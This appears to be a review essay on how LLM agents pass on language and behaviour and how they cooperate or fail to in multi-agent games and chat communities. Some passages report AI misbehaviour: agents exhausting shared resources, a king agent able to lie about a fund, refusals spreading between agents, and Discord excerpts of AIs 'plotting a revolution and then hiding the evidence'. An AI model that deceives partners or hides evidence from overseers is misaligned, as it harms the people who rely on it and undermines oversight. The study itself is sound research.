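An agent can copy a text it has seen in full, but if it has seen only part of a language, it has to fill in the rest itself. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) used what agents filled in to study what kind of language suits a model. Their agents, which ran on Llama 3 70B, learned names for scenes that the prompts described in words. Each scene had one, two or three copies of one of three shapes, in one of three colours, which made 27 possible scenes. The first names were random syllables such as "watopo".

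In each generation, two agents learned names for 15 scenes and then played a guessing game, in which one named a scene and the other tried to pick it out. Their vocabularies changed as they played. Afterwards, they named all 27 scenes, including the 12 they had never seen, and the next generation learned some of these names. Six chains ran for eight generations.

The languages soon became easier to learn. After one generation, agents reproduced the names in their prompts with far fewer errors, much as people do in similar experiments. But the names also grew longer, and more of them covered several scenes. The share of distinct names fell from 71% in the first generation to 52% in the last, or from about 19 names to 14 for the 27 scenes. Success in the guessing game did not improve.

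In one first-generation run, for example, the agent used "ginu" for one of the shapes, "pepi" for the number two and "pitite" for three, so it could combine words to name scenes it had never seen. But "ginupepi" meant two of that shape in any colour, so a partner could not tell which colour the agent meant.

In comparable experiments with people, the need to be understood usually prevents such ambiguity, and names tend to become shorter. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the agents' names grew because the whole vocabulary fits into the prompt, so names that are easy to remember offer no advantage. Repetition may also have reinforced itself, because the researchers always used the model's most probable continuation, and a name that already appears twice in the prompt becomes more probable in the next answer.

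Both transmission and the researchers' selection influenced these languages. In each generation, the researchers kept only the vocabulary of the agent whose names were more structured, meaning that similar scenes had similar names. Structure still did not increase significantly over the generations. The selection may have contributed to the ambiguity, since similar scenes with the same name also count as having similar names.

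### Two copies of one model in conversation

Agents in a conversation can see everything written so far, whereas an agent in a chain sees only the latest text. Anthropic reported the best-known attractor in conversations in the system card (a developer's account of its tests of a new model) that it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

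In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each and found the word "consciousness" in every one, 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that the conversations differed in flavour and in where they ended, but basically all followed this path.

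Anthropic calls the final state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) cite the writer Scott Alexander's possible explanation that small tendencies add up over many turns if each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone. They add that the phenomenon remains poorly understood.

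These conversations all started in much the same way, so their similar endings are weak evidence of an attractor, which has to draw in content from different starting points. Anthropic's automated safety tests provide better evidence. The model had a specific task or role in these tests, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of the interactions still reached the same state within 50 turns. The attractor therefore also draws in conversations that start quite differently, but its pull is usually too weak to overcome a task in that time.

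The set-up also contributed to the result. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically once they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude but before any "bliss". In the fixed-length conversations, they had to keep writing when they might otherwise have stopped.

Conversations between copies of newer Claude models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third party's summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. It reports that the bliss ending occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and disappeared from the 4.5 models onward. The table gives approximate figures for three newer models.

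| Model | Most common topic | Most common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Exchanges of single emoji (65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Only some models, therefore, tend toward spiritual bliss when they talk to each other. The newer endings look like what models write when they have nothing left to say but the harness still requires another turn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no section on such conversations.

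### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping tested whether one model can make another's habits more like its own. Two agents debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. Each model debated a copy of itself, and most also debated at least one other model. To compare the replies, they converted each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic.

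Debates between copies began in a similar place but ended in a different region for each model. The same thing happened when the researchers assigned no sides, and repeats of selected debates ended in similar regions. These checks are better evidence than the paper's main separation score. For a model $A$ and its nearest neighbour $B$, the score divides the average squared distance between the two models' endpoints by $W_A$, the average squared distance of $A$'s endpoints from their own centre. If $g$ is the distance between the two centres, this equals

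$$\frac{g^2+W_A+W_B}{W_A}=1+\frac{g^2+W_B}{W_A}.$$

Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score exceeds 1 even when two clusters have the same centre. Two identical clusters would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. These four may still be distinct, because a model gets a lower score when its endpoints are more scattered than its neighbour's.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the final replies they gave in separate debates with copies of themselves. Some of this closeness can be explained without an attractor, because two replies from the same conversation often address the same points.

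The models differed in how far they moved from their usual endpoint towards their partner's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (the whole distance). GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.67, although the paper lists only one partner for it, GPT-4o mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average of 0.27. Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation itself more than any other model, and its partners did this more with Claude Haiku than when debating copies of themselves. The conversation itself was also Claude Haiku's most common topic in Anthropic's open-ended experiment. This habit looks like a real attractor because it appeared from two very different starting points, a formal debate and an invitation to do anything.

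When two models were mixed, they moved towards each other but also sideways by about 80% of the distance between their usual endpoints, so the result was not a simple average. However, ordinary variation between debates would also count as sideways movement. Perez and colleagues saw something similar when they alternated Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in the same chain. The chain's attractor often lay between those of the two models, but not always.

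### People in the chain

The simple model can also describe chains that include people. Suppose that models write a share $p$ of the versions, with a pull $k_m$ towards $x_m^*$, and that people write the rest, with a pull $k_h$ towards $x_h^*$. If they take turns in random order, the average text settles at

$$\frac{p\,k_m\,x_m^*+(1-p)\,k_h\,x_h^*}{p\,k_m+(1-p)\,k_h}.$$

The table gives examples for texts that start at 0 and models with a pull of 0.1 towards 1. People write half of the versions in every row except the first.

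| People's contribution | Average after ten rewrites | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| No people | 0.65 | 1 |
| Errors but no pull | 0.40 | 1 |
| Pull of 0.1 towards 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pull of 0.3 towards 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

People who only pass texts on slow the change per rewrite but do not affect where the texts end up. That end point does shift when people have a bias of their own. After ten rewrites, however, the two cases give similar values (0.40 and 0.33), so a short experiment can hardly distinguish them.

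This makes the existing results hard to interpret. For example, Shiiku and colleagues' half-and-half story network ended with an intermediate vocabulary. People may have changed where the vocabulary was heading, or they may only have slowed it, in which case it would have kept moving in later rounds. Mixing members with different attractors should, if anything, increase variety, but opinions varied least in Gaubert and colleagues' half-and-half network, which was run only once.

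*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* reports that human populations preserved machine discoveries after the machines had left. But people may be less faithful when they retell a story, because keeping its cheerful tone doesn't help them the way keeping a strategy that works helps players.

People and models may also change content in the same direction. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), cited by Perez and colleagues, found that chains of models favour some of the same content as people, including gender stereotypes and information about threats. Including people in a group might not even slow the drift toward such content.

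A better experiment would start chains on both sides of the models' attractor and run them until the average stops moving. It would also need all-human chains, to find out where the same texts end up when only people pass them on.

### When change counts as culture

Perez and colleagues count any socially transmitted information as culture, so a chain of paraphrases qualifies from the first copy. A narrower definition also requires what group members pick up from each other to persist as members or conversations change.

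By the narrower definition, a strong attractor is evidence against culture. When the slope $s$ is 0, the starting value of a property does not affect its value in the final text. That value comes from the prior that the agents share, not from what they passed to each other. But a text can lose one property and keep others. Fifty rephrasings removed most of the anger from the comment about Vietnam, yet the last agent's version still ended the friendship for largely the same reasons, which that agent could have learned only from the agents before it.

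Supporters of cultural attraction theory, from which Perez and colleagues take the idea of an attractor, could object that this standard is too strict. They argue that human traditions also become stable partly because people keep transforming them in the same direction. But human groups also differ from each other in ways that outlast their members. A fair test for agents would therefore be to start two populations of the same model with different content, replace every member over time, and check whether the populations still differ.

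The artificial languages come closest to passing this test. Each generation began with new agents, and no agent could have known from its training that "pepi" means two. The syllables therefore came from earlier agents, though the tendency towards long and ambiguous names may come from the model.

Spiritual bliss does not count as culture, because each pair of copies reached it without contact with any other pair, and nothing carried over when the conversation ended. It could become part of a culture if agents recorded it in a shared memory and later agents adopted it, including agents that would not have reached it on their own.

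## Cooperation when members' interests conflict

Agents can coordinate without giving anything up. In the naming game, both partners gained from choosing the same letter, so even a completely selfish agent would try to match. Drivers who spread evenly over two roads don't make a sacrifice either, since any of them would lose time by switching.

A public goods game creates a real conflict of interest. Each of $n$ members starts with $e$ units and puts some amount $c_i$ into a common pot. The researcher multiplies the pot by $r$ and divides it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Member $i$ ends up with

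$$\pi_i=e-c_i+\frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j.$$

With $n=4$, $e=10$ and $r=1.6$, each unit in the pot returns 0.4 to every member. The member who contributes it loses 0.6, and the other three gain 1.2 in total. In the table, each member gives either everything or nothing.

| Members who give | Each giver ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
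| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

A member gains 6 by keeping their units, whatever the others do. But if all four keep their units, each ends with 10 instead of the 16 they would have if everyone gave. Agreement is not a sign of cooperation here, because a group in which nobody gives is also unanimous.

### Strategies written in advance

Large groups are slow and expensive to run when a language model chooses every move. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this by prompting a model to describe a strategy in ordinary language, then prompting the same model to turn the description into a short program. The programs then played without the model, so they were not agents in the sense used so far, but they could still react to earlier rounds. Developers could also read such a program before letting it act for anyone.

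Each prompt specified one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish, using synonyms such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, 9,216 in total. Every game had 20 rounds. In each round, players chose between two actions, knowing only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

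- In the public goods game, a contribution costs 1 unit and the pot doubles.
- In the collective risk game, a contribution also costs 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and an intensive harvest takes twice as much as a restrained one. The stock recovers fully if everyone shows restraint, but a single round in which everyone harvests intensively destroys it for good.

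The same attitude produced different strategies in different models. Willis and colleagues ran each program through every possible history of a seven-round game with four players. In the public goods game, the Collective strategies of Claude and GPT cooperated 68% and 67% of the time, but Gemini's did so only 39% of the time. Gemini's were closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's usually cooperated if even one had. Selfish strategies cooperated between 8% and 14% of the time.

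The researchers then combined each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare as the group's total payoff, on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%). In the public goods game, welfare in the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. In the common resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four regardless of the mix, but in groups of 64 they reached only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective.

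### Users who copy what pays

To find out which strategies would spread, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' assistants played four games in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user $i$ then looked at one random other user $j$ and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}},$$

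where $\pi$ is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who switched received a new strategy of the copied type. Occasionally, a model or attitude also changed at random. Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations, and the researchers ran 100 simulations for each game and group size.

Earning more makes little difference to whether someone is copied in a single comparison. Users copy someone who earned the same with probability 0.5, and someone who earned 0.1 more with probability 0.525. But small advantages add up, so if there were only two types of assistant and one always earned 0.1 more, its share of users would grow from half to 99% in about 90 generations.

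The table shows the averages over the last 100 generations.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23% score in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. A group that contributes nothing scores above zero because the scale's zero point is an even worse outcome, in which contributions fall just one short of the threshold and are all wasted.

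### Why small groups did better

In any public goods group, free riders earn more than contributors. Collective strategies can therefore spread only if they end up in successful groups often enough to make up for that disadvantage. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four to this selection between groups, because a small group is more likely to consist entirely of Collective strategies.

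In a simplified example, Collective players contribute in the first round and continue only while everyone else does, and Selfish players never contribute. In a group of four Collective players, each earns 40 units over 20 rounds. In any other group, contributions stop after one round and everyone earns about 20. If half of all users are Collective, a Collective player has a 1 in 8 chance of being grouped with three others. Collective players then average 22.6 units and Selfish players 20.8, so the Collective attitude spreads.

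In a group of 64, a Collective player has practically no chance of meeting 63 others. Collective players average 20.0 and Selfish ones 21.0, so the same rule now does worse than selfishness. A more tolerant rule does worse still. If half of the 64 players keep contributing despite the free riders, each contributor earns about 1 unit per round and each free rider about 2.

Larger groups also made selfishness more tempting. Because the pot always doubled, a contributor got back half of each contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. In the common resource game, one player who harvests intensively shrinks the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four and by less than 1% in a group of 64. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of having more members from the effect of each member's actions mattering less to their own payoff. Raising the pot's multiplier in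 proportion to group size would keep a contributor's return constant.

In the collective risk game, selection between groups could not help the Collective attitude much, because the best outcome requires only half the group to contribute. If all four members contribute, each earns 2 units. If only two contribute, those two still earn 2 and the other two earn 3. The Collective strategies tended to contribute too often, so groups full of them had no advantage over groups that included some free riders. Welfare still reached 57%, probably because Selfish strategies also contributed sometimes.

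Success in the common resource game depended more on the model than on whether its strategies were Collective or Selfish. By the end, 84% of users in groups of four had chosen Gemini, with 43% using its Collective strategies and 41% its Selfish ones.

The imitation model assumes that users know what others earn and care about nothing else. Willis and colleagues point out that it leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. Its players cannot talk, recognise each other, build a reputation, punish anyone or choose their partners, and nobody changes the rules when a resource collapses. The results depend on how strongly payoffs affect copying, although larger groups remained riskier at the other settings the researchers tried. They present the results as a warning about risks, not a forecast. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes *CoopEval*, a benchmark that compares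 mechanisms that might sustain cooperation among agents.

### Giving regardless of the stakes

A large population need not be a problem if its groups stay small. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), models chose every move in a collective risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pot falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability $p$.

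The researchers used the payoffs from these games to calculate which of five models would spread through imitation. In a population of one group of six, the model that contributed least won, because it always earned more than the others in its group, even when it caused the group to fail. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, a model that caused its group to fail also fell behind players in other groups, and at moderate and high risk a model that contributed exactly its fair share won. Willis and colleagues, by contrast, kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups.

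The experiment also shows why a high contribution rate can be misleading. Each player keeps $40(1-p)$ units on average if nobody contributes, and 20 if everyone contributes a fair share of 20, so contributing is better for the group only when $p$ is above one half. When $p=0$, contributions are lost and benefit nobody, yet four of the five models still contributed. Four also gave roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk.

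A contribution that helps nobody is not cooperation, and resembles the agreeableness of the Smallville agents, who accepted suggestions when nothing was at stake. The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split, but removing this wording changed little. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, though only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. Several models identified the better option in separate questions but barely changed their contributions.

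The models also did not adapt properly to their partners. When five scripted partners never contributed, the group could not reach the target and any contribution was wasted, but no model consistently gave nothing. Groups of copies of one model would not have revealed this, because their members all give similar amounts. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a related gap between group results and individual behaviour. Its agents reproduced the early decline and later stabilisation of cooperation in a human experiment, but did not respond to their neighbours' choices as people had.

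### Two experiments from 2024

Earlier work had found large differences between models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game, in which one agent in each pair may give units to the other, who receives double the amount. Each agent started with 10 units and alternated between donor and recipient for 12 rounds. No two agents met twice, so donors could benefit from giving only through their reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what its partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

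After each generation, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became more generous on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement, and GPT-4o's populations became less generous in all five runs.

Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

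When donors could also spend some of their own units to take units away from a recipient, Claude's populations became richer and Gemini's much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%, which would be about four of the 7,200 encounters in all five runs. Claude's gain must therefore have come from the threat of punishment or from chance differences between runs.

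Selection may explain the growing generosity, but Claude might also tend to write a more generous strategy whenever it revises one. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out the second explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting by adding a condition without selection.

The other influential experiment, GovSim, tested whether agents could preserve a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents chose their catches privately, then saw everyone's catch and discussed it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. The agents could therefore take 10 tons each indefinitely, but catches of 20 tons each would empty the lake in the first month.

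Two other scenarios applied the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river. Each model had 15 runs in all. GPT-4o preserved the resource for 12 months in 53% of them, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most smaller models never succeeded. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%.

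Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures in GovSim to agents' inability to foresee the long-term effects of their catches. A collapse therefore does not prove that the agents were selfish, since even a selfish agent would want fish next month. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did improved survival, and discussion reduced overuse by 21%.

### What newer models do with a shared resource

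Newer models can preserve a resource reliably when all agents have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a fund that doubles after each round, up to a limit of $120. In some versions, one agent acted last, after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss", which could take up to $30 like the others, or a "king", which could take everything left. In another version, the king also told the others how much was in the fund, and could lie. The table shows how often the fund lasted for 12 rounds, with five runs per entry.

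| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who reports the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o also rose from 53% to 100%, so the high figures for equal agents do not by themselves show progress since GovSim. Agents have less incentive to take from the shared resource in Borah's game. An agent that takes $3 gains 1 point but loses 0.75 points, because all members share the value of whatever remains. GPT-5's results show that a model can preserve a resource when its copies have equal power and exhaust it when one copy can take everything.

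In a version closer to GovSim, newer models still often failed. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents shared a fishery, and each needed seven units of fish per round to survive. There was enough for everyone, but the fishery lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 21 of 40 runs (52.5%). This rose to 75% when agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

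When the fishery could not feed all five, laws barely helped. Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member so the rest could survive, but rarely passed them. In a controlled vote on one such law, 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the member who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The agents' willingness to sacrifice a member therefore depended heavily on how the ballot presented the decision.

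### When people know that a partner is an AI

Many experiments have found that people cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, an effect called the "machine penalty". *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, adds that people are more willing to exploit machines and feel less guilty about it. But it finds no consistent effect of AI on cooperation overall.

Conversation may remove the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. In each round, partners earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other partner earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

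| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | About 8 percentage points lower |

The AI partner's advantage was only marginally significant and was no longer detectable in the last three games. More importantly, the experiment had no human pairs without chat, so although it provides no evidence of a machine penalty when people can talk, it cannot rule one out when they can't.

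People could have cooperated with the AI out of self-interest. If a partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns $30/0.2=150$ points on average, while defecting from the start earns $37+4\times17=105$. GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating and retaliated after a defection, so cooperation was profitable. When chat was available before every round, 40% of people appeared to cooperate unconditionally with the AI and 15% with a human partner. But partners defected so rarely that the estimates cannot reliably distinguish unconditional cooperators from people who would have retaliated.

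The agent's behaviour may also affect the penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 people for dilemmas with language-model agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. They report that the fair agents overcame the penalty.

In a larger group, people may not know whom to blame for a low total. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one simple program play ten rounds of a public goods game. They told participants that the program was either a person or an AI, and showed them only the group's total contributions. People contributed about the same amount with either label. In a statistical test, the difference was below 5 of the 100 tokens that each player received per round.

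That estimate may be too precise. The researchers count about 40 independent observations for each combination of label and program, but these come from groups of three people, so only about 13 groups are independent. The program followed a fixed rule instead of using a language model, so the experiment tests the effect of the label, not how language models behave in a group.

### Agents that steer a network towards cooperation

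These experiments used only one artificial player at a time, so they cannot show how many agents a group should include. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) studied this question mathematically in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*. In their model, each position in a network has $k$ neighbours. Ordinary members either cooperate or defect, and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. A cooperator gives up $c$ to give each neighbour a benefit $b$. Bots occupy a randomly chosen share of the positions and follow a fixed rule.

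Some bots reward cooperators and give defectors nothing. Cooperation is then more common than defection in the long run if the share of bots exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{(c/b)\,k-1}{k-1}.$$

With four neighbours and a benefit 3.5 times the cost, the threshold is about 5%. Bots that neither reward nor punish anyone also help by separating cooperators from some of the defectors who would exploit them, but with these bots the threshold rises to about 17%.

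In simulations with 800 positions, adding bots increased cooperation until they held 40% to 50% of the positions. Beyond that, bots separated cooperators from each other and prevented cooperation from spreading.

No people took part. Fu and colleagues also ran simulations with language-model agents as the bots, but the other members still followed programmed rules. The mathematical results assume that payoffs influence copying only slightly, and real people may not copy successful neighbours at all. The optimum is therefore a hypothesis to test in mixed groups of people and bots.

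*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game, in some cases with simple bots. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, and the bots were effective even when participants knew they were bots. Adding bots that returned cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, much like the rewarding bots in the mathematical model, was less effective.

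## Chat communities where people and models are peers

In the experiments so far, researchers decided who could interact with whom and what each interaction was about. Act I, a community on the chat platform Discord, dropped most of these restrictions. People and language models wrote in the same channels, and any of them could address any other.

A developer known as ampdot ran Act I in 2024 and described it in a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. Its most active human member was janus, the pseudonymous author of *Simulators*, an essay about language models. About 20 to 30 people took part, three or four of them on a typical day.

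### How Act I worked

Some members were models that used their own names: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and Hermes 3 405B. Others were characters, such as Keltham from the web serial *Project Lawful* and François Arago, a nineteenth-century French scientist. According to ampdot, Keltham and a character called January ran on Claude 3 Opus, and the other characters ran on the base version of Llama 405B. A base model has had no instruction tuning, so it continues text in the style of what came before.

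Ampdot writes that members could reply at the same time, choose whom to talk to, start conversations and leave them, but does not explain how a model made these choices. The blog post *llm groupchats*, by a developer who wanted to build something similar, describes three systems that handle turns differently. In the chat program SillyTavern, a bot replies when someone mentions it, and others then join in at random according to a "talkativeness" setting. In AutoGen, a moderator picks the next speaker. On the platform Shapes, the developer's three bots each answered a person's message and then stayed silent until someone wrote again or reacted. In a screenshot, a bot in any of these systems could appear to have decided to join the conversation, even if ordinary code made the decision.

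Ampdot also says that Act I had no unattended loops in which models talked only to each other, and mentions bringing in people skilled at manipulating language models.

The argument for treating models as equal members was that most evaluations give the researcher a special status, with the researcher asking and the model answering. Ampdot calls this arrangement "contrived and sanitized". In future, many agents under different people's control will deal with each other and with the public, sometimes with no operator present. Ampdot hoped an open community would show how such agents behave before these interactions happen on a large scale. Ampdot also had a more personal reason, having been developing a "pro-social" AI character and wanting it to grow up among other AIs instead of in a sterile environment.

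People and models were equals in conversation, but people had control. They chose the models and set up the characters, and ampdot began removing inactive bots when the server reached Discord's limit of 50.

### Three reports and how to test them

Ampdot reports that refusals spread from one model to others, that agents took on each other's personalities, and that agents running on the same model spoke as one collective. The simplest alternative explanation is that the models were continuing the text in their context. In one sense this must be true, since agents with fixed weights can pick up behaviors from each other only through text. Researchers can still test whether the effect depends on who wrote the text, whether it extends to new situations, and whether it lasts after the text is removed from the context.

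The refusals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in ampdot's word, ended up "infecting" other agents. A transcript with several refusals makes another refusal a likely continuation, especially for a base model. The other agents might also have refused the same request if Sonnet had never spoken. To test these explanations, a researcher could copy a conversation just before another agent replies and make four versions of it. One keeps Sonnet's refusals, one replaces them with helpful answers, one attributes them to a person, and one presents them as a quotation from an unrelated chat. If the agent refuses equally often in all four, Sonnet's refusals did not spread. If it refuses more often in the three versions that contain refusals, regardless of their source, it is continuing the text. If it refuses most often when the refusals carry Sonnet's name, it is responding to Sonnet in particular.

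Suppose the agent refuses 10% of the time in one version of a conversation and 30% in another. With about 62 replies to each version, a standard test would detect the difference four times out of five. But these replies would all be to versions of a single conversation, so the researcher would need to repeat the comparison with many others.

Ampdot also reports an opposite effect, in which some "jailbroken" agents, which no longer kept to their usual restrictions, became more resistant to refusals after seeing Sonnet refuse. Both effects may be real, but if contact can make agents refuse either more or less, almost any change would seem to confirm that they influence each other, unless someone predicts beforehand which agents will change in which direction.

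ampdot's example of agents adopting personalities is that Gemini picked up behaviours of base models. Gemini may only have been imitating the style of recent messages, an effect that should fade as those messages drop out of the prompt. A test could delete the base models' messages and then give Gemini choices that never came up in the conversation, such as whether to keep a promise that has become inconvenient. If Gemini has only copied a style, it should choose as it would have without meeting the base models. If its choices have moved towards theirs, "personality" is a better description. Act I also allowed a simpler check. Its channels did not share their history, so an agent that had changed in one channel should have behaved as before in another. If it did not, the text of the first channel cannot have been the cause.

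In the third report, agents that ran on the same model, especially Claude Opus, described themselves as one collective agent with a shared consciousness and intentions, although they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them they ran on the same model. One agent may simply have written "we", and the others may have continued the pattern. Their shared prior could also incline each of them towards this theme, much as pairs of Claude Opus 4 drifted towards discussing cosmic unity in Anthropic's experiments.

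A researcher could ask each agent privately, before any talk of unity, which other members run on its model. If three of the six other members do, an agent that guesses will name exactly those three only one time in 20. The researcher could then add characters that run on a different model and have another program reword everyone's messages to hide differences in style. If the Opus agents include these outsiders in their "we" as readily as they include each other, they are continuing a conversation about unity rather than recognising copies of themselves. To show that the agents share intentions, the researcher would also need to compare them with copies that have never met, since such copies often make the same choices anyway. None of these tests could show whether the agents share a consciousness.

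In another of ampdot's examples, Llama 405B Instruct had started writing incoherently, and the Arago character called on Opus to bring it back. Ampdot takes this as evidence that different agents can help each other stay coherent. This example has a similar gap, because the Llama agent might have recovered without Opus. The same list includes an occasion when it recovered by itself.

Even if the rival explanation is correct, the behaviour can have real consequences. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes janus's simulator theory, in which everything a model does is pretence, including answering questions as a helpful assistant. The essay gives the example of someone who plays a barbarian warlord at a fair so faithfully that he raises a horde and robs the local bank. Similarly, an agent that refuses only because the transcript is full of refusals still leaves its user without an answer. Knowing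 the cause would still be useful, because if refusals spread through the text alone, deleting them should stop the spread.

### The surviving record of Act I

Act I was invite-only, and two moderators had to approve each newcomer. Ampdot expected it to produce 15 to 45 gigabytes of logs a day and wanted to archive them, but no public dataset of the conversations appears to exist. Outsiders can see only the excerpts that members chose to share, mostly on Twitter. Ampdot gave two examples of posts that reached the public. One, with 240,000 views, was about AIs evolving their own culture, and the other, with 120,000, was about AIs plotting a revolution and then hiding the evidence. Uneventful chat would have attracted less attention, so the excerpts are probably not typical. Ampdot listed failing to share insights with other researchers among the project's main risks.

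Janus and Antra Tessera have since founded Anima Labs (2025), a research institute that also studies models in Discord communities. It has published transcripts of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about being withdrawn from service, and research on how models represent emotions internally. Neither project tests the three reports from Act I.

However, the institute has built a tool, Anima Labs' *ChapterX*, that would make such tests much easier. It runs models in Discord and logs exactly what each model received before it replied. Researchers can also fork a conversation by starting a thread from an earlier message. Access to the original models is a bigger obstacle. According to Antra Tessera, Anthropic has announced the end of general API access to Claude 3 Opus, leaving the model available only to subscribers of its chat service and to researchers who apply.

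### The AI Village

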